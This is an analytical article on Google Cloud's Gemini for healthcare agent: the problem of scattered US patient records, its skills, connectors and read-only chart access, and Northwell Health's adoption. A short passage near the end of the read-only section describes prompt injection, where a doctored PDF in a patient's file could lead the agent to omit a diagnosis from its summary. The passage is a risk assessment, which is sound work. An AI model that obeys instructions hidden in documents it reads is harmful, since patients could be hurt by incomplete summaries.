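# Gemini for healthcare: Google Cloud's AI agent platform for hospitals and health insurers

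## Scattered patient records and administrative work in US healthcare

Gemini for healthcare is an AI agent that Google Cloud, Google's business-computing division, sells to American hospitals and health insurers. Google released it in the US as a preview, before general availability, on 10 November 2026. It uses patient charts, billing platforms, clinical guidelines and Medicare data to carry out multi-step tasks, such as summarising a patient's history or checking what an insurance plan covers. According to *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’* (Constantin, 2026), the agent can read but not change charts kept in Epic and Oracle Health, the largest US suppliers of hospital record software, so a doctor or nurse still makes every entry.

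In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2026), bases the case for the product on the claim that US healthcare keeps patient records, coverage policies and clinical evidence in systems that do not work together. That is broadly right, and the causes are much older than current AI.

### Why one patient has many records

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or clinic uses to keep its patients' charts. Under a 2009 law, the federal government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs, and each organisation chose and configured its own product. A patient who sees a family doctor, a cardiologist and an out-of-town emergency department may therefore have three charts, none of them complete. Even two unrelated hospitals that use the same EHR product, such as Epic, keep separate databases. Laboratories, imaging centres and pharmacies also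 have their own systems. A health system, which runs hospitals and clinics under one management, can reduce the problem by moving all its sites to one EHR, but only for the care it delivers itself.

Payment creates a second set of records. In the US, the provider that delivers care and the payer that pays for it, usually an insurer, are mostly separate organisations. The payer's files consist largely of claims, which are itemised requests for payment. A claim for a CT scan records the date and the diagnosis that prompted the scan, but not what the radiologist saw. The insurer can therefore see which services a patient received from different providers, but it lacks the clinical detail that each hospital holds about the care it gave. When a worker changes jobs and gets a new insurer, that insurer starts a new claims history.

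Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is the standard meant to let these systems exchange data. It divides a record into small units, such as one lab result, one prescription or one allergy, gives each a fixed layout, and lets outside programs request them over the web. Federal rules require certified EHRs to offer a FHIR interface. But FHIR standardizes the layout of data much more strictly than the content. Two hospitals may file the same blood test under different local codes, and much of what a doctor wants to know, such as why a colleague stopped a drug, is in free-text notes. A program also has to know which system to query and have permission to do so.

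A hospital that joins a health information network can query the other members for a patient's records, which helps when it doesn't know where to ask. A federal framework, TEFCA, links the networks to one another. Joining is voluntary. The US has no national patient number, so the networks match people on details such as name, birth date and address. A changed surname or a mistyped digit can lead to a missed chart or, worse, someone else's. The networks also developed around treatment, so a doctor treating a patient can use them more readily than a billing clerk or an insurer's reviewer can. The records often arrive as a long document separate from the local chart, and someone has to read it and decide which of two medication lists is right. These problems are a large part of why medical offices still use fax machines. Any two offices can exchange faxes without a shared data format, but someone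 has to retype the pages.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, governs how providers, payers and their contractors handle identifiable health information. It requires hospitals and insurers to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with a vendor such as Google before the vendor may handle patient data for them. The BAA is a contract that binds the vendor to protect the data.

### One patient, from referral to payment

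Suppose a family doctor refers a woman with a painful knee to an orthopaedic surgeon. The doctor's EHR produces a referral letter. The surgeon's practice runs a different EHR and receives the letter by fax, so a clerk does the first copying by hand, typing the woman's name, birth date, insurance number and complaint into a new chart.

The clerk then checks her insurance. An electronic query usually shows whether the plan is active and how much of the deductible remains. It often does not show whether the plan covers a particular scan or requires approval first, so the clerk logs in to the insurer's web portal, types the member number again and copies the answer into the chart.

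*Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026) describes patients filling out forms on a clipboard with information they have already entered online, then answering the same questions aloud. Staff then type in the answers. A surgeon may also want to see an earlier scan from another hospital, and if nobody can find it in time, it is easier to order a new one. John D'Angelo, an emergency physician who now runs Northwell Health in New York, told Gioino that he might order a CT scan without knowing whether the patient had already had four for the same condition.

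The surgeon decides on an MRI, and the insurer requires prior authorization, meaning it must approve the scan before it will cover it. A staff member opens the chart and the insurer's form in separate windows and copies symptoms, earlier treatments and dates from the chart into the form.

After the scan, a coder turns the clinical notes into standard diagnosis and procedure codes, and billing software uses them to build a claim. The claim passes through a clearinghouse, a company that checks the format and routes claims to the right insurer. Insurers' staff copy information too. Google Cloud's *Measuring the administrative burden on U.S. healthcare workers* (2024), a survey that Google commissioned, included questions for insurers' claims staff about entering member and claim information into the claims system and matching charges against patient records. If the insurer pays, software can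 post most of the payment automatically. If it refuses (a denial), someone at the practice finds the supporting passages in the chart and writes an appeal, the formal request to reverse the decision.

"Humans are acting as an integration layer today," Aashima Gupta, Google Cloud's head of healthcare strategy, told Gioino. That description fits at least five separate jobs in the knee patient's case.

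It also explains why vendors now sell agents and not just chatbots. A clerk who pastes an insurer's policy into a chatbot and asks whether it covers a knee MRI gets a paragraph back, then does the rest of the work herself. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and uses software tools to complete a task. Told to prepare the approval request, it would open the chart, find the insurer's current policy, compare each criterion with the notes, fill in the request and leave it for a member of staff to check. Kurian uses the term "orchestration layer" for software that coordinates work across existing systems in this way. Agents also bring different risks. A chatbot's wrong answer goes no further than its reader unless the reader acts on it, but an agent that retrieves the wrong patient's scan at the first step can take four more steps based on that scan before anyone checks.

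### The 28 hours

People who argue for such products often cite two numbers. Kurian used the first at the launch, writing that clinicians have to spend nearly 28 hours a week on "manually reconciling information". He linked to the 2024 survey, but it did not measure the time clinicians spend on that task.

The Harris Poll ran the survey online for Google from 26 August to 9 September 2024. It questioned 821 healthcare workers, 209 insurance workers and 2,079 members of the public. The workers saw a list of administrative tasks, ticked the ones they perform every week, and entered the hours they spend on each. Executives and administrators ticked tasks on behalf of the staff at their facility. Harris counted an unticked task as zero hours and capped the weekly total at 60. The resulting totals were nearly 28 hours a week for clinicians, 34 for medical office staff and 36 for claims staff.

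For providers, the list included keeping patient records, completing insurance forms, scheduling, making follow-up calls to patients, working with a translator, requesting lab work and ordering supplies. It did not include reconciling information between systems. Some of that work is presumably counted under other items, such as the 3.8 hours a week that clinicians reported for keeping records detailed and accurate, but so is a lot of plain typing. Another 2.8 hours went to documenting procedures and treatments, which somebody would have to do even if every system in the country were connected.

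The total adds up people's estimates of their own time on separate tasks, and such sums tend to run high, particularly where tasks overlap, as when a nurse who documents a treatment is also maintaining the record. Google's published margin of error, plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, applies to percentages for the whole provider sample, not to average hours. Google did not publish how many of the 821 were clinicians, and referred readers to Harris for the sizes of subgroups. The clinician category also combines doctors and nurses, whose working weeks differ. Google had a commercial interest in the survey as well. On 17 October 2024, the day it released the results, Google Cloud (2024) announced the general availability of two healthcare data products and cited the 28 hours in support of them.

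Google Cloud described the 28-hour figure accurately in 2024, when its press release on the survey (Google Cloud, 2024) attributed the time to administrative tasks such as record-keeping, insurance forms and referrals. Google's second launch post in November 2026 stayed close to that, judging by the summary in Newsroom America's *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare to Cut Administrative Burden* (2026), which says clinicians lose the hours to paperwork and administrative tasks. Kurian's post of the same day instead describes the hours as reconciling work. In the trade press, Pennic's *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer* (2026) went further, saying that providers spend the 28 hours reconciling clinical information across EHRs, claims clearinghouses and insurers' policy portals. These last two descriptions narrow the figure from administrative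 work in general to the work the product does.

Whether 28 hours a week is a fair figure for administrative work in general depends almost entirely on the definition. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, collected nearly 18,000 responses from physicians in 2024. *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (Berg, 2025) reports that they worked an average of 57.8 hours a week, with 27.2 on direct patient care, 13 on indirect care and 7.3 on administrative tasks. Administrative tasks include prior authorization, insurance forms and meetings, while documentation, order entry and referrals count as indirect care. Together the two categories take about 20 hours, still well short of 28, though the respondents were all physicians at organisations that had chosen to take part.

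A second comparison is more favorable to Google. Becker's ASC's *Physician work demands, broken down* covers a May 2025 survey of 920 physicians by CHG Healthcare, a medical staffing company, and Hanover Research. The physicians reported 45 hours of scheduled shifts a week and 15 more hours of administrative tasks outside them. Paperwork, documentation and administration also took 33% of their shift time, or roughly another 15 hours, for a total of about 30 hours a week.

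The figure of 28 hours a week is believable if it covers nearly everything clinicians do away from the patient. It would be almost half of the average physician's week in the American Medical Association's data, though Gupta (2024), in *How gen AI can help doctors and nurses ease their administrative workloads*, oddly put it at "more than a third". It is much too high as an estimate of the time that connected records would save, which none of these surveys measured.

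### The 25% to 35%

Gioino wrote that the American Hospital Association estimates administrative costs at 25% to 35% of US health spending. The range comes from the association's *Making Health Care More Affordable*, a seven-page policy paper from June 2026. The paper gives it at the end of a passage on EHRs, quality reporting, cybersecurity tools, contracting, billing, prior authorization and data analytics, as the cost of "this administrative staff and technology". It is unclear whether the range includes insurers' own overheads.

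The American Hospital Association's April statement to a congressional hearing, *AHA Statement on House Ways and Means Affordability Hearing with Hospital CEOs* (2026), valued 2.4% of 2025 health spending at $135 billion. That implies total spending of about $5.6 trillion, and an administrative share somewhere between $1.4 trillion and $2 trillion.

Neither document gives a source or method for the estimate. The April statement footnotes many of its other figures, but introduces this one only with the phrase "is now estimated" and doesn't identify who made the estimate. A 2025 paper, *Trends in hospital administrative costs*, cites research that puts administration lower, at 15% to 30% of US health spending. The two ranges overlap by only five percentage points. Administration seems to take a large share of spending, probably more than a seventh, but it seems unsafe to base a savings forecast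 on any particular percentage.

Not all of this spending is waste. The association itself accepts that some administrative systems are necessary and that EHRs and security tools are very useful. An AI agent would add to the spending before it saved anything, since hospitals pay Google for it by the seat or by usage.

The association also has an interest in the argument, since it represents nearly 5,000 hospitals, health systems and other care organisations, and it attributes much of the administrative cost to regulators and insurers. It estimates that hospitals spent over $43 billion in 2025 trying to collect payments that insurers owed them, which is only 2% to 3% of the administrative total implied by the association's range.

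According to the 2026 paper *Who measures the measurers*, the number of administrative staff at American non-profit acute care hospitals has grown at more than five times the rate of frontline clinical staff since 2003, and these hospitals carry two to three times the administrative burden of Canadian public hospitals. The advisory firm Trilliant Health found that US hospitals' administrative costs rose from 186% of their direct patient care costs in 2011 to 199% in 2023. The Healthcare Financial Management Association covered this analysis in *Administrative costs outpace direct patient care at US hospitals* (2025). Trilliant took its data from the cost reports that hospitals file with Medicare, which hospitals have criticised as misleading.

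## How Gemini for healthcare works

Gemini for healthcare consists of the general workplace agent that Google announced in October 2026, plus instructions for healthcare tasks and links to healthcare systems. It is not a new AI model. This description comes from HelenTech's *Google Cloud、医療向け AI「Gemini for healthcare」を発表。米国でプレビュー版を提供開始* (2026), a Japanese account of Google's announcement.

Constantin lists seven launch customers for the US preview: the hospital groups HCA Healthcare, Northwell Health and Hartford HealthCare; the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts; Highmark Health, which owns both an insurer and hospitals; the health services company Optum; and Stanford School of Medicine. Google Cloud generally supplies preview products as is, with limited support, and may change them before general availability.

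Hospitals and insurers pay per seat or by use. A seat makes sense for a clerk who prepares insurance requests all day, and paying by use makes sense for a surgeon who wants a summary twice a week. Usage bills for an agent are hard to predict because one request can set off a dozen searches and several rounds of model processing. A patient with twenty years of records will probably cost more than a healthy new patient.

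### The general agent underneath

*Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) introduced the Gemini agent on 8 October. An employee gives the agent an objective, and it plans the steps and retains context about the organisation. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reported that the agent works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365 without constant input from the user. It can also pass parts of a job to specialised sub-agents. A sub-agent is typically a separate run of a model that has a narrower task and returns only its result. This is useful for long records because one sub-agent can read ten years of cardiology letters and return a half-page summary.

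Google announced the agent in October and offered it only to enterprise customers in private preview. The healthcare version appeared 33 days later, so it is built on software that few organisations can have used for long.

Language models do not remember earlier sessions unless the surrounding software stores information and feeds it back to them. Remembering how a clinic likes its summaries laid out can save staff some typing. But stored information needs particular care in a hospital, because carrying a detail from one patient's chart into the next patient's summary could hurt someone. It is unclear how Google keeps clinic preferences separate from patient information.

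Google Cloud has also built versions of Gemini for government, financial services and legal work, according to Constantin. Kurian justified the healthcare version by arguing that a general AI model is not enough for the industry. He is probably right, because a general model can explain what an MRI is but lacks details such as which knee MRIs a particular insurer covers this month, or where a particular hospital files scans from elsewhere.

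### Skills

A skill is a package of expert-written instructions and context for carrying out one workflow. In most agent software that uses skills, the agent starts with a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when a task matches its description. Google's skills probably work similarly. A skill does not retrain the model, so a hospital can change one by editing text.

Google supplies five agents at launch. Pennic names four of them, and HelenTech describes five tasks. The two lists roughly match as follows.

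| Skill | Main users | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Chart synthesis | Clinicians | Uses the EHR and outside records to list current and resolved problems, allergies and discrepancies between medication lists |
| Chart preparation | Clinicians and clinic staff | Checks recent events, current medicines, outstanding tests and consent forms before a visit or procedure |
| Prior authorization and appeals | Providers' insurance staff | Sets chart evidence against the insurer's policy, points out missing documents and drafts appeals |
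| Medical necessity review | Insurers' reviewers | Compares incoming requests with medical policy and links its findings to the documents |
| Benefit determination | Insurers' member-service staff | Uses the plan's benefits booklet to estimate a member's costs and check whether a provider is in network |

Three of the five concern insurance. For benefit determination, the agent also shows its calculation step by step. For example, if an MRI costs $900 under the plan, and the patient has $400 of her deductible left and pays 20% of the price above that, she owes $400 plus 20% of $500, or $500 in total. But if the deductible balance is out of date and she has already met it, she owes only 20% of $900, or $180. The member-service worker couldn't spot that error from the $500 total alone, but can see in the steps which deductible balance the agent used and check it.

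Customers can also write their own skills. Pennic describes this as letting hospitals and insurers "build and enforce custom organizational rules", but "enforce" seems too strong if the rule exists only as text, because a language model usually, but not always, follows its instructions. A hospital that wants a blood-thinner check before every operation also needs ordinary software that blocks the next step until someone has done the check.

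Custom skills also need upkeep. If an analyst copies an insurer's criteria into a skill and the insurer revises them in January, the agent will keep preparing requests that meet last year's criteria. It would be safer for the skill to have the agent look up the current policy each time.

### Connectors

A connector lets the agent retrieve data from another system. At launch the agent can read charts in Epic and Oracle Health, and Google plans to add NextGen Healthcare, whose software is common in doctors' practices, in the coming months. Practices that use another EHR will presumably have to wait or arrange a custom link. Other connectors reach billing platforms, clinical guidelines and Medicare datasets. According to Gioino, the guidelines include those of the BMJ, the British medical publisher, and the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Medicare publishes its coverage rules, and an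 agent could consult them when preparing a request for an older patient.

Hospitals can use the connectors without moving or restructuring their data. The connectors also apply the permissions users already have in each source system, so a nurse who cannot open psychiatric notes in Epic should not be able to see them through Gemini.

This is a sensible design, but the agent inherits any weaknesses in the existing permissions. Hospitals often give staff broad access to charts, since a locked record can be dangerous in an emergency, and rely on audit logs to catch snooping. Those arrangements depend on a person being able to read only so many charts in an hour, and an agent can read far more. Restricted access can also cause problems, because the agent's summary will leave out any part of a record it cannot open, and the reader needs to know that something is missing. It is unclear whether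 Gemini warns the reader when this happens.

Partners can supply connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for linking AI models to outside data and tools. The partner runs a server that gives the agent a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The agent's software then sends the request and passes the reply to the model.

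*GoodRx Launches MCP Integration with Google Cloud Gemini for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) describes one of these links, which supplies current prescription prices. A doctor deciding between two drugs could ask what each would cost the patient. The agent would presumably send GoodRx the drug, dose and quantity and get back a price. GoodRx was one of seven partners that signed up on launch day, along with UiPath, which sells software for automating repetitive computer work. On 25 November, *Waystar to Bring Revenue Cycle Intelligence to Google Cloud’s Gemini for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) reported MCP connectors from Waystar, a healthcare payments company. The connectors let staff check a patient's insurance eligibility by asking in ordinary language.

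Google promotes this ability to work with other companies' tools (Hughes, 2026, *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*). It gives Google only a limited advantage over rivals, because a company that has built an MCP server for Gemini can offer much the same server to users of other agents. MCP also doesn't improve the quality of the data, so the agent still has to handle hospitals' different local codes. It is unclear whether the Epic and Oracle Health connectors use MCP. Those systems' FHIR interfaces would be the obvious way to connect.

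### Partner agents and integrators

Some partners provide whole agents, such as the ASCO Oncology Guideline Assistant mentioned in Pennic's launch article. A guideline connector returns passages for Gemini to interpret, while a partner agent can interpret some of the guidance itself and return an answer. For example, if an oncologist asked Gemini about treatment for a patient with stage III colon cancer, Gemini could pass the question to the ASCO assistant.

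The organisation that writes the guidelines can keep its own assistant up to date, but the answers are harder to check. The ASCO assistant might misread the guideline, or Gemini might leave out a fact about the patient, such as poor kidney function, when it passes the question on. The oncologist needs a citation to the guideline passage itself, because a citation to the assistant's reply would only help confirm that Gemini had repeated the reply correctly.

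Google also works with seven consulting and technology firms that build custom workflows: Accenture, Deloitte, Cognizant, PwC, KPMG, Slalom and Wipro. Their involvement suggests that many customers will need outside help to set up the connections, write the local skills and test them on real charts. The fees for that work come on top of what Google charges.

Pennic presents the partner arrangements as a way to prevent lock-in to a single vendor, and they help to some extent. A hospital can replace its consultants or its guideline assistant, and it can probably move the text of a custom skill to another agent easily. But it would have to retest the skill with the new agent and its connectors, which is likely to be the expensive part.

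### Model choice and routing

The fourth layer is the platform that runs the agent, where customers can choose models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google says it never uses customer data to train its foundation models. Gemini for healthcare builds partly on products Google announced in April 2026. *Welcome to Google Cloud Next ‘26* (Kurian, 2026) describes a platform for building and governing agents, and additions to Google's workplace AI app, including skills and an inbox for managing agents' work.

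The platform sends simple administrative jobs, such as finding a clinic's fax number, to fast, cheap models and complex clinical work to stronger reasoning models. The general Gemini agent already routed tasks to suitable models to keep costs down, as MediaPost's *Google Launches AI Agent For Enterprise Workflows* (2026) reported in October.

The software can misjudge how hard a task is because it has to decide before any model has done it. For example, "What medicines does she take?" is a clinical question if two hospitals hold different medication lists. If the software treats it as a simple lookup, a cheap model may return whichever list it finds first. Benefit estimates are administrative work, but a patient may use one to decide whether to have a scan.

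Routing also complicates testing. A hospital might check 200 chart summaries, be satisfied, and then find that a later update sends the same job to a different model. It would want to keep the same model for each skill it has tested, or at least log which model wrote each summary. It is unclear whether the preview allows either.

### Preparing a chart, step by step

Suppose the surgeon has recommended an operation for the woman with the painful knee, and she has a pre-operative visit on Thursday. The surgeon's hospital uses Epic, and the agent can also reach her cardiologist's records. In the steps below, "documented" means that Google or coverage of the launch describes the function. The order of the steps and the details marked as inferred are based on how such agents usually work.

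1. Objective (documented). A nurse asks the agent to prepare the chart for Thursday's visit. She does not have to list the systems it should search.

2. Plan (documented, details inferred). The agent plans the steps itself, and the chart-preparation skill tells it to cover recent events, current medicines, outstanding tests and consent forms. The plan is probably a list of queries, such as visits since the last appointment and lab orders that have no result yet.

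3. Permission check (documented, timing inferred). The agent can retrieve only what the nurse's own permissions allow. Most likely Epic checks each query as it arrives and refuses those she could not make herself.

4. Retrieval (documented, method inferred). The agent reads the Epic chart and the outside records. If the record is very long, it probably searches for relevant parts and does not read every page. This may be the most delicate step of all, since the model cannot summarise a document that the search failed to find. The agent also has to be sure that the cardiologist's records belong to the same woman.

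5. Choice of model (documented, allocation inferred). The platform might give the check for a signed consent form to a cheap model and the comparison of medicines to a stronger one.

6. Conflict flagging (documented, method inferred). The cardiologist's chart lists apixaban, a blood thinner, and the hospital's list does not. Patients often have to stop taking it a few days before an operation, so the surgeon needs to know. The agent should show both lists with their dates and leave the question open, because the records may not settle it. Somebody has to ask her. If both lists omit the drug there is no conflict to flag, even though both are wrong. HelenTech describes the comparison of medicines under chart synthesis, so the agent may need to use that skill as well.

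7. Cited summary (documented). The agent writes the summary and gives a source for each finding. The nurse can open the cardiologist's note and see whether apixaban is really there.

8. Human review (documented, procedure inferred). A doctor or nurse makes any decisions and any changes to the chart. How they record that they have checked the summary is unclear, and each hospital will probably have to set its own rule. A sensible one would require them to open the sources for medicines and allergies every time, and leave the rest to their judgement.

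### What read-only access prevents

The agent cannot write back to Epic or Oracle Health. FHIR treats reading and changing a record as separate operations, so an EHR can let a program read records without letting it change them. If the hospital sets up the connection this way, the EHR will refuse any change the agent attempts, regardless of the model's output. This is a much stronger safeguard than a rule in the agent's instructions.

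This rules out some of the worst errors. The agent cannot delete an allergy, enter a diagnosis in the wrong patient's chart or change a dose. It also cannot put a mistake directly into the record, where other hospitals could retrieve and copy it.

Staff still have to type changes into the record themselves. Once the nurse has confirmed with the patient that she takes apixaban, the nurse has to add it to the hospital's medication list. Gioino writes that the agent cannot change records "for now", so it may be able to later. That would save more time, but it would also make the review step much more important.

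Read-only access does not stop anyone from acting on a wrong summary. If the search misses the cardiologist's note, the summary omits the blood thinner apixaban, nobody tells the patient to stop taking it, and she arrives for surgery with the drug in her system. The mistake can also enter the record if a nurse pastes the summary into her own note, where it looks like her own finding.

Source citations solve part of this problem. They are good for catching invented or misread facts if someone opens them, but the source itself may be out of date. They are much less useful for catching omissions, because a missing drug has no citation. A nurse who wants to be sure that nothing is missing has to repeat the agent's work by going through the record herself.

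The restriction applies to charts but may not cover everything else the agent can reach. The general Gemini agent completes tasks in email, chat and document software. A summary sent to the wrong colleague is a privacy breach even if the chart is unchanged, and a false statement in an appeal letter can cause harm once the insurer receives it. It is unclear how far the healthcare version limits such actions.

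Outside documents also bring a security risk. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, so a doctored PDF in a patient's file could make the agent leave a diagnosis out of its summary. Read-only access would stop the agent from changing the chart, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of omission.

### From record search to agents

Google Cloud had already sold versions of several of these parts. The Claims Acceleration Suite, from 2023, turned the documents in prior authorization requests and claims into structured data, so insurers' staff had less to read and retype. Google also developed Med-PaLM, a language model for medical questions. Google Cloud's healthcare page lists separate tools for medical imaging.

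The closest predecessor of the chart skills is Vertex AI Search for Healthcare, which lets clinicians search patient notes and ask questions about them. Google Cloud (2024) announced updates to it, Healthcare Data Engine and the MedLM models at an industry conference in March 2024. Google Cloud declared the search tool generally available that October, but still limited it to customers on an approved list. The company described it as a way for developers to build tools for healthcare workers, so on its own it was of little use to a hospital without developers.

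Healthcare Data Engine takes an older approach to scattered records. It helps an organisation build a common data platform as the foundation for AI tools. Gemini's connectors leave the data where they are and fetch them when a task requires it, so an organisation can start sooner. But a data team that builds a common platform can clean the records once for everyone, matching up patients and test codes, whereas an agent that fetches records on demand may have to repeat that work every time.

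In March 2025, Google Cloud made Gemini 2.0 available in its search tool and added the ability to search tables, charts and diagrams (Google Cloud, 2025). The tool's users included MEDITECH, which is another EHR vendor, and Suki, which makes a voice assistant for doctors. Google's *How healthcare organizations are using generative AI search and agents* gives the example of a doctor using Suki to ask when patients with a significant family history should start colon cancer screening, and getting a short answer.

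Agents for specific jobs came later. Healthcare Dive reported that Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, was introducing an agent to give neonatal intensive care nurses information on best practices and policies. Another agent summarised lab results so that primary care staff could draft notes to patients more quickly. Google also worked with IKS Health, which provides billing and other services to doctors, on software that detects when a treatment may need prior authorization. In March 2026, Google Cloud was still promoting its Vertex AI platform to healthcare organisations as a place to build custom agents. The November release gives customers five ready-made workflows and one agent to run them.

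### What Google has not published

AiSeek's *Google Cloud launches Gemini for healthcare to connect health systems* (2026), a machine-written news summary, notes that Google announced the product without giving the number of records summarised or authorizations reviewed, or any measured time savings. Google also did not explain how customers set the guardrails or how human oversight applies to each task. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have provided this information or published error rates for any of the five skills. When Healthcare Dive interviewed Aashima Gupta about Google's earlier products, the company also did not share publicly how many healthcare organisations used its AI.

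Pennic's article on Waystar gives the one number that has appeared since the launch. Pennic reports that Waystar's integration cuts the time needed to analyse claims by up to 75%. This is a partner's maximum figure for one billing task, and it does not measure how much time a nurse saves on a chart.

For chart preparation, a hospital would want to know how often a summary leaves out an important medicine, how often it includes a wrong one, how often the cited source supports the statement, and how long staff take to check the summary. Suppose a nurse needs 15 minutes to prepare a chart by hand and 10 minutes to check one prepared by the agent. The agent saves her five minutes if she can do other work while it runs. If she checks nothing, it saves her all 15, so a large time saving could mean that summaries aren't being checked properly.

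Error rates for single steps would not be enough either. If an agent gets each step of a six-step task right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody catches them, it gets the whole task right only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). A clinic with 20 appointments a day would then get roughly two faulty summaries a day. The 98% is hypothetical, and the true figure could be much better or worse.

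By early December, the preview had been available for less than four weeks, which is not long enough for a decent study of time saved in hospitals. Google has less excuse for the lack of accuracy data, since it could have tested the skills on sample charts and published the results on launch day.

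## Northwell Health and the joining of patient records

Northwell Health is the largest health system in New York, and its chief executive, John D'Angelo, blames scattered records for part of the high cost of American healthcare. D'Angelo, who had previously managed 18 emergency departments and more than 60 urgent care centres at Northwell, took over in October 2025. At that time, Northwell had 28 hospitals, more than 1,000 outpatient facilities and about 104,000 employees, and treated more than three million people a year in New York and Connecticut. Its 2025 operating income was $248 million on revenue of $20 billion, a margin of 1.2%, according to *Northwell posts 1.2% operating margin in 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

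### Thirty record systems

Much of the scattering of patient records is inside Northwell itself. According to Nancy Beran, its chief quality officer for outpatient care, about 5,000 physicians and at least 1,500 other clinicians used more than 30 EHRs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inside Northwell’s $1.2B plan to unify 30+ EHRs with Epic* reported her account in 2025 and added that the hospitals already shared one record. A patient who moved between Northwell hospitals therefore had a single chart, but one whose Northwell cardiologist sent her to a Northwell emergency department might have had two.

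Northwell is spending $1.2 billion, nearly five times its 2025 operating income, to replace all of these systems with Epic. In 2023, Northwell Health's *Northwell selects Epic to deliver next generation electronic health record* set out the aim of having one patient record at every site, introduced in phases from 2025. Northwell completed the first major switch in late 2025 and scheduled the second, in its Central Region on Long Island, for 30 May 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *9 Epic updates in 30 days*. The second wave covers 40,000 users.

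Northwell's digital chief defended the region-by-region approach in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Rip the Band-Aid off’* as less disruptive and easier to control. Some smaller systems prefer to switch everything over in a single day so that staff never have to use the old and new software side by side. Northwell's staff will be using both until about 2027.

Northwell's hospitals have long used Sunrise, an EHR that Altera Digital Health now sells, and Google has not announced a connector for it. Gemini can presumably read charts at the sites that have moved to Epic and needs a custom link for the others. Even at the Epic sites, Gemini may be unable to read some older records, because hospitals that change EHRs usually copy over medicines, allergies and recent results and leave the rest in an archive.

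Mergers add more patient-record systems. In April 2025, Connecticut approved Northwell's takeover of Nuvance Health, a $3 billion group that includes Danbury Hospital (Connecticut Office of Health Strategy, *Office of Health Strategy, Nuvance Health and Northwell Health Reach Agreed Settlement*, 2025). It is unclear which EHRs Nuvance brought. Northwell's finance chief, Michele Cusack, expected Epic to cover the combined organisation within two to three years.

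The Epic project should therefore remove most of the fragmentation inside Northwell whether or not Gemini works. It has already done so for 11 outpatient pharmacies, where staff at one site previously could not always see another site's prescriptions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic is reshaping Northwell’s pharmacy operations*. Epic also has a built-in way for its customers to exchange records, and several of Northwell's big neighbours, including NYU Langone and Mount Sinai, use Epic too. Gemini would then mostly read, compare and summarise records that Northwell can already obtain. That is a smaller contribution than joining the records, though still useful to a doctor who has ten minutes and a 300-page record.

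### What D'Angelo hopes for and what Northwell has measured

D'Angelo told Gioino that emergency doctors treat people without their medical history even though "the information is out there somewhere". Doctors have to search for it or make assumptions, which can lead to a CT scan the patient may not need. He believes scattered records have led to higher costs and overuse of care, but he gave no count of repeat scans at Northwell.

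He also said that for every 10 minutes doctors spend with a patient, they spend 20 on the computer, documenting the visit and tracking down old information. This looks like a national figure rather than a Northwell one. For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Sinsky and colleagues had observers follow 57 US physicians for a total of 430 hours. The physicians spent 27% of the working day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work, or about 18 minutes for every 10 with patients. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, the ratio works out to only about seven and a half minutes for every 10. Part of the gap is probably due to differing definitions, because typing while the patient talks can count as time with the patient or time on the computer.

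Gemini's chart skills can shorten only the part of the 20 minutes spent searching for old information. The doctor still has to document the visit. Northwell is using a different product for that, an ambient scribe from Abridge that listens to the visit and drafts the note. It announced in October 2025 that it would deploy the scribe across its 28 hospitals. Northwell's chief digital officer, Kristin Myers, described encouraging early feedback in *Northwell Health's chief digital officer on AI and helping clinicians* (Southwick, 2026) but gave no figures for time saved. She wanted to see the pilot results repeated "at scale" first, which seems right.

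Results from other hospitals suggest modest time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of five US hospitals over more than two years. Scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, a fall of 10%, and 13 fewer minutes in the EHR overall, a fall of 3%. A 3% cut would turn D'Angelo's 20 minutes into a little over 19. Chart summaries might save more or less time than scribes, but the study suggests that software can perform a task without removing most of the time spent on it.

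Northwell has worked with Google on similar projects before. *At Northwell Health, data interoperability and AI saves time and lives* (Lou and Lorenzen, 2021) described a project that used Google's cloud tools to help follow up worrying lung nodules found on scans. Google Cloud and Northwell announced a broader collaboration in July 2022 (Google Cloud, 2022). Its aims included digital scheduling, automated dealings with insurers and summaries of medical information, according to Hospital Management. HIT Consultant (2022) also described plans for a shared data platform that would recommend actions to nurses and doctors as well as summarize information.

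Those aims overlap heavily with what Google is selling in 2026. Northwell does not appear to have published results from the 2022 work, so it is hard to tell whether the new agent builds on work that succeeded or replaces work that failed. The models are far better now, which is a decent reason to try again. Neither Northwell nor Google appears to have published how many staff use the new agent, at which sites or for which tasks.

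### The fifth CT scan

D'Angelo gave the example of a patient who had already had four CT scans for the same condition. Such a patient might be a man who arrives at a Northwell emergency department on a Sunday night with severe pain in his side. He has had kidney stones before, and four CT scans for them in three years: one at another Northwell hospital, one at an independent imaging centre and two at a hospital in New Jersey. He remembers having only a couple of scans. The doctor wants to decide within half an hour whether to send him for a fifth.

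The agent's summary can prevent an unnecessary scan only if someone starts the search early enough for the summary to appear before the scan. In a busy emergency department, staff may order tests soon after a patient arrives, sometimes before a doctor has examined the patient. Northwell could have the agent prepare a chart for every arrival, but under usage pricing it would pay for every search, including those for minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

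The agent then has to find four scans in three organisations. The Northwell scan is easy to find if that hospital has moved to Epic and the scan's report was transferred. The New Jersey scans are harder, because a connector to Northwell's Epic system does not by itself give access to another organisation's records. The New Jersey hospital has to share its records through Epic's exchange or a health information network. The imaging centre may share its records only with the doctor who ordered the scan. An insurer's claims could at least show that the scan took place, but they can take weeks to arrive.

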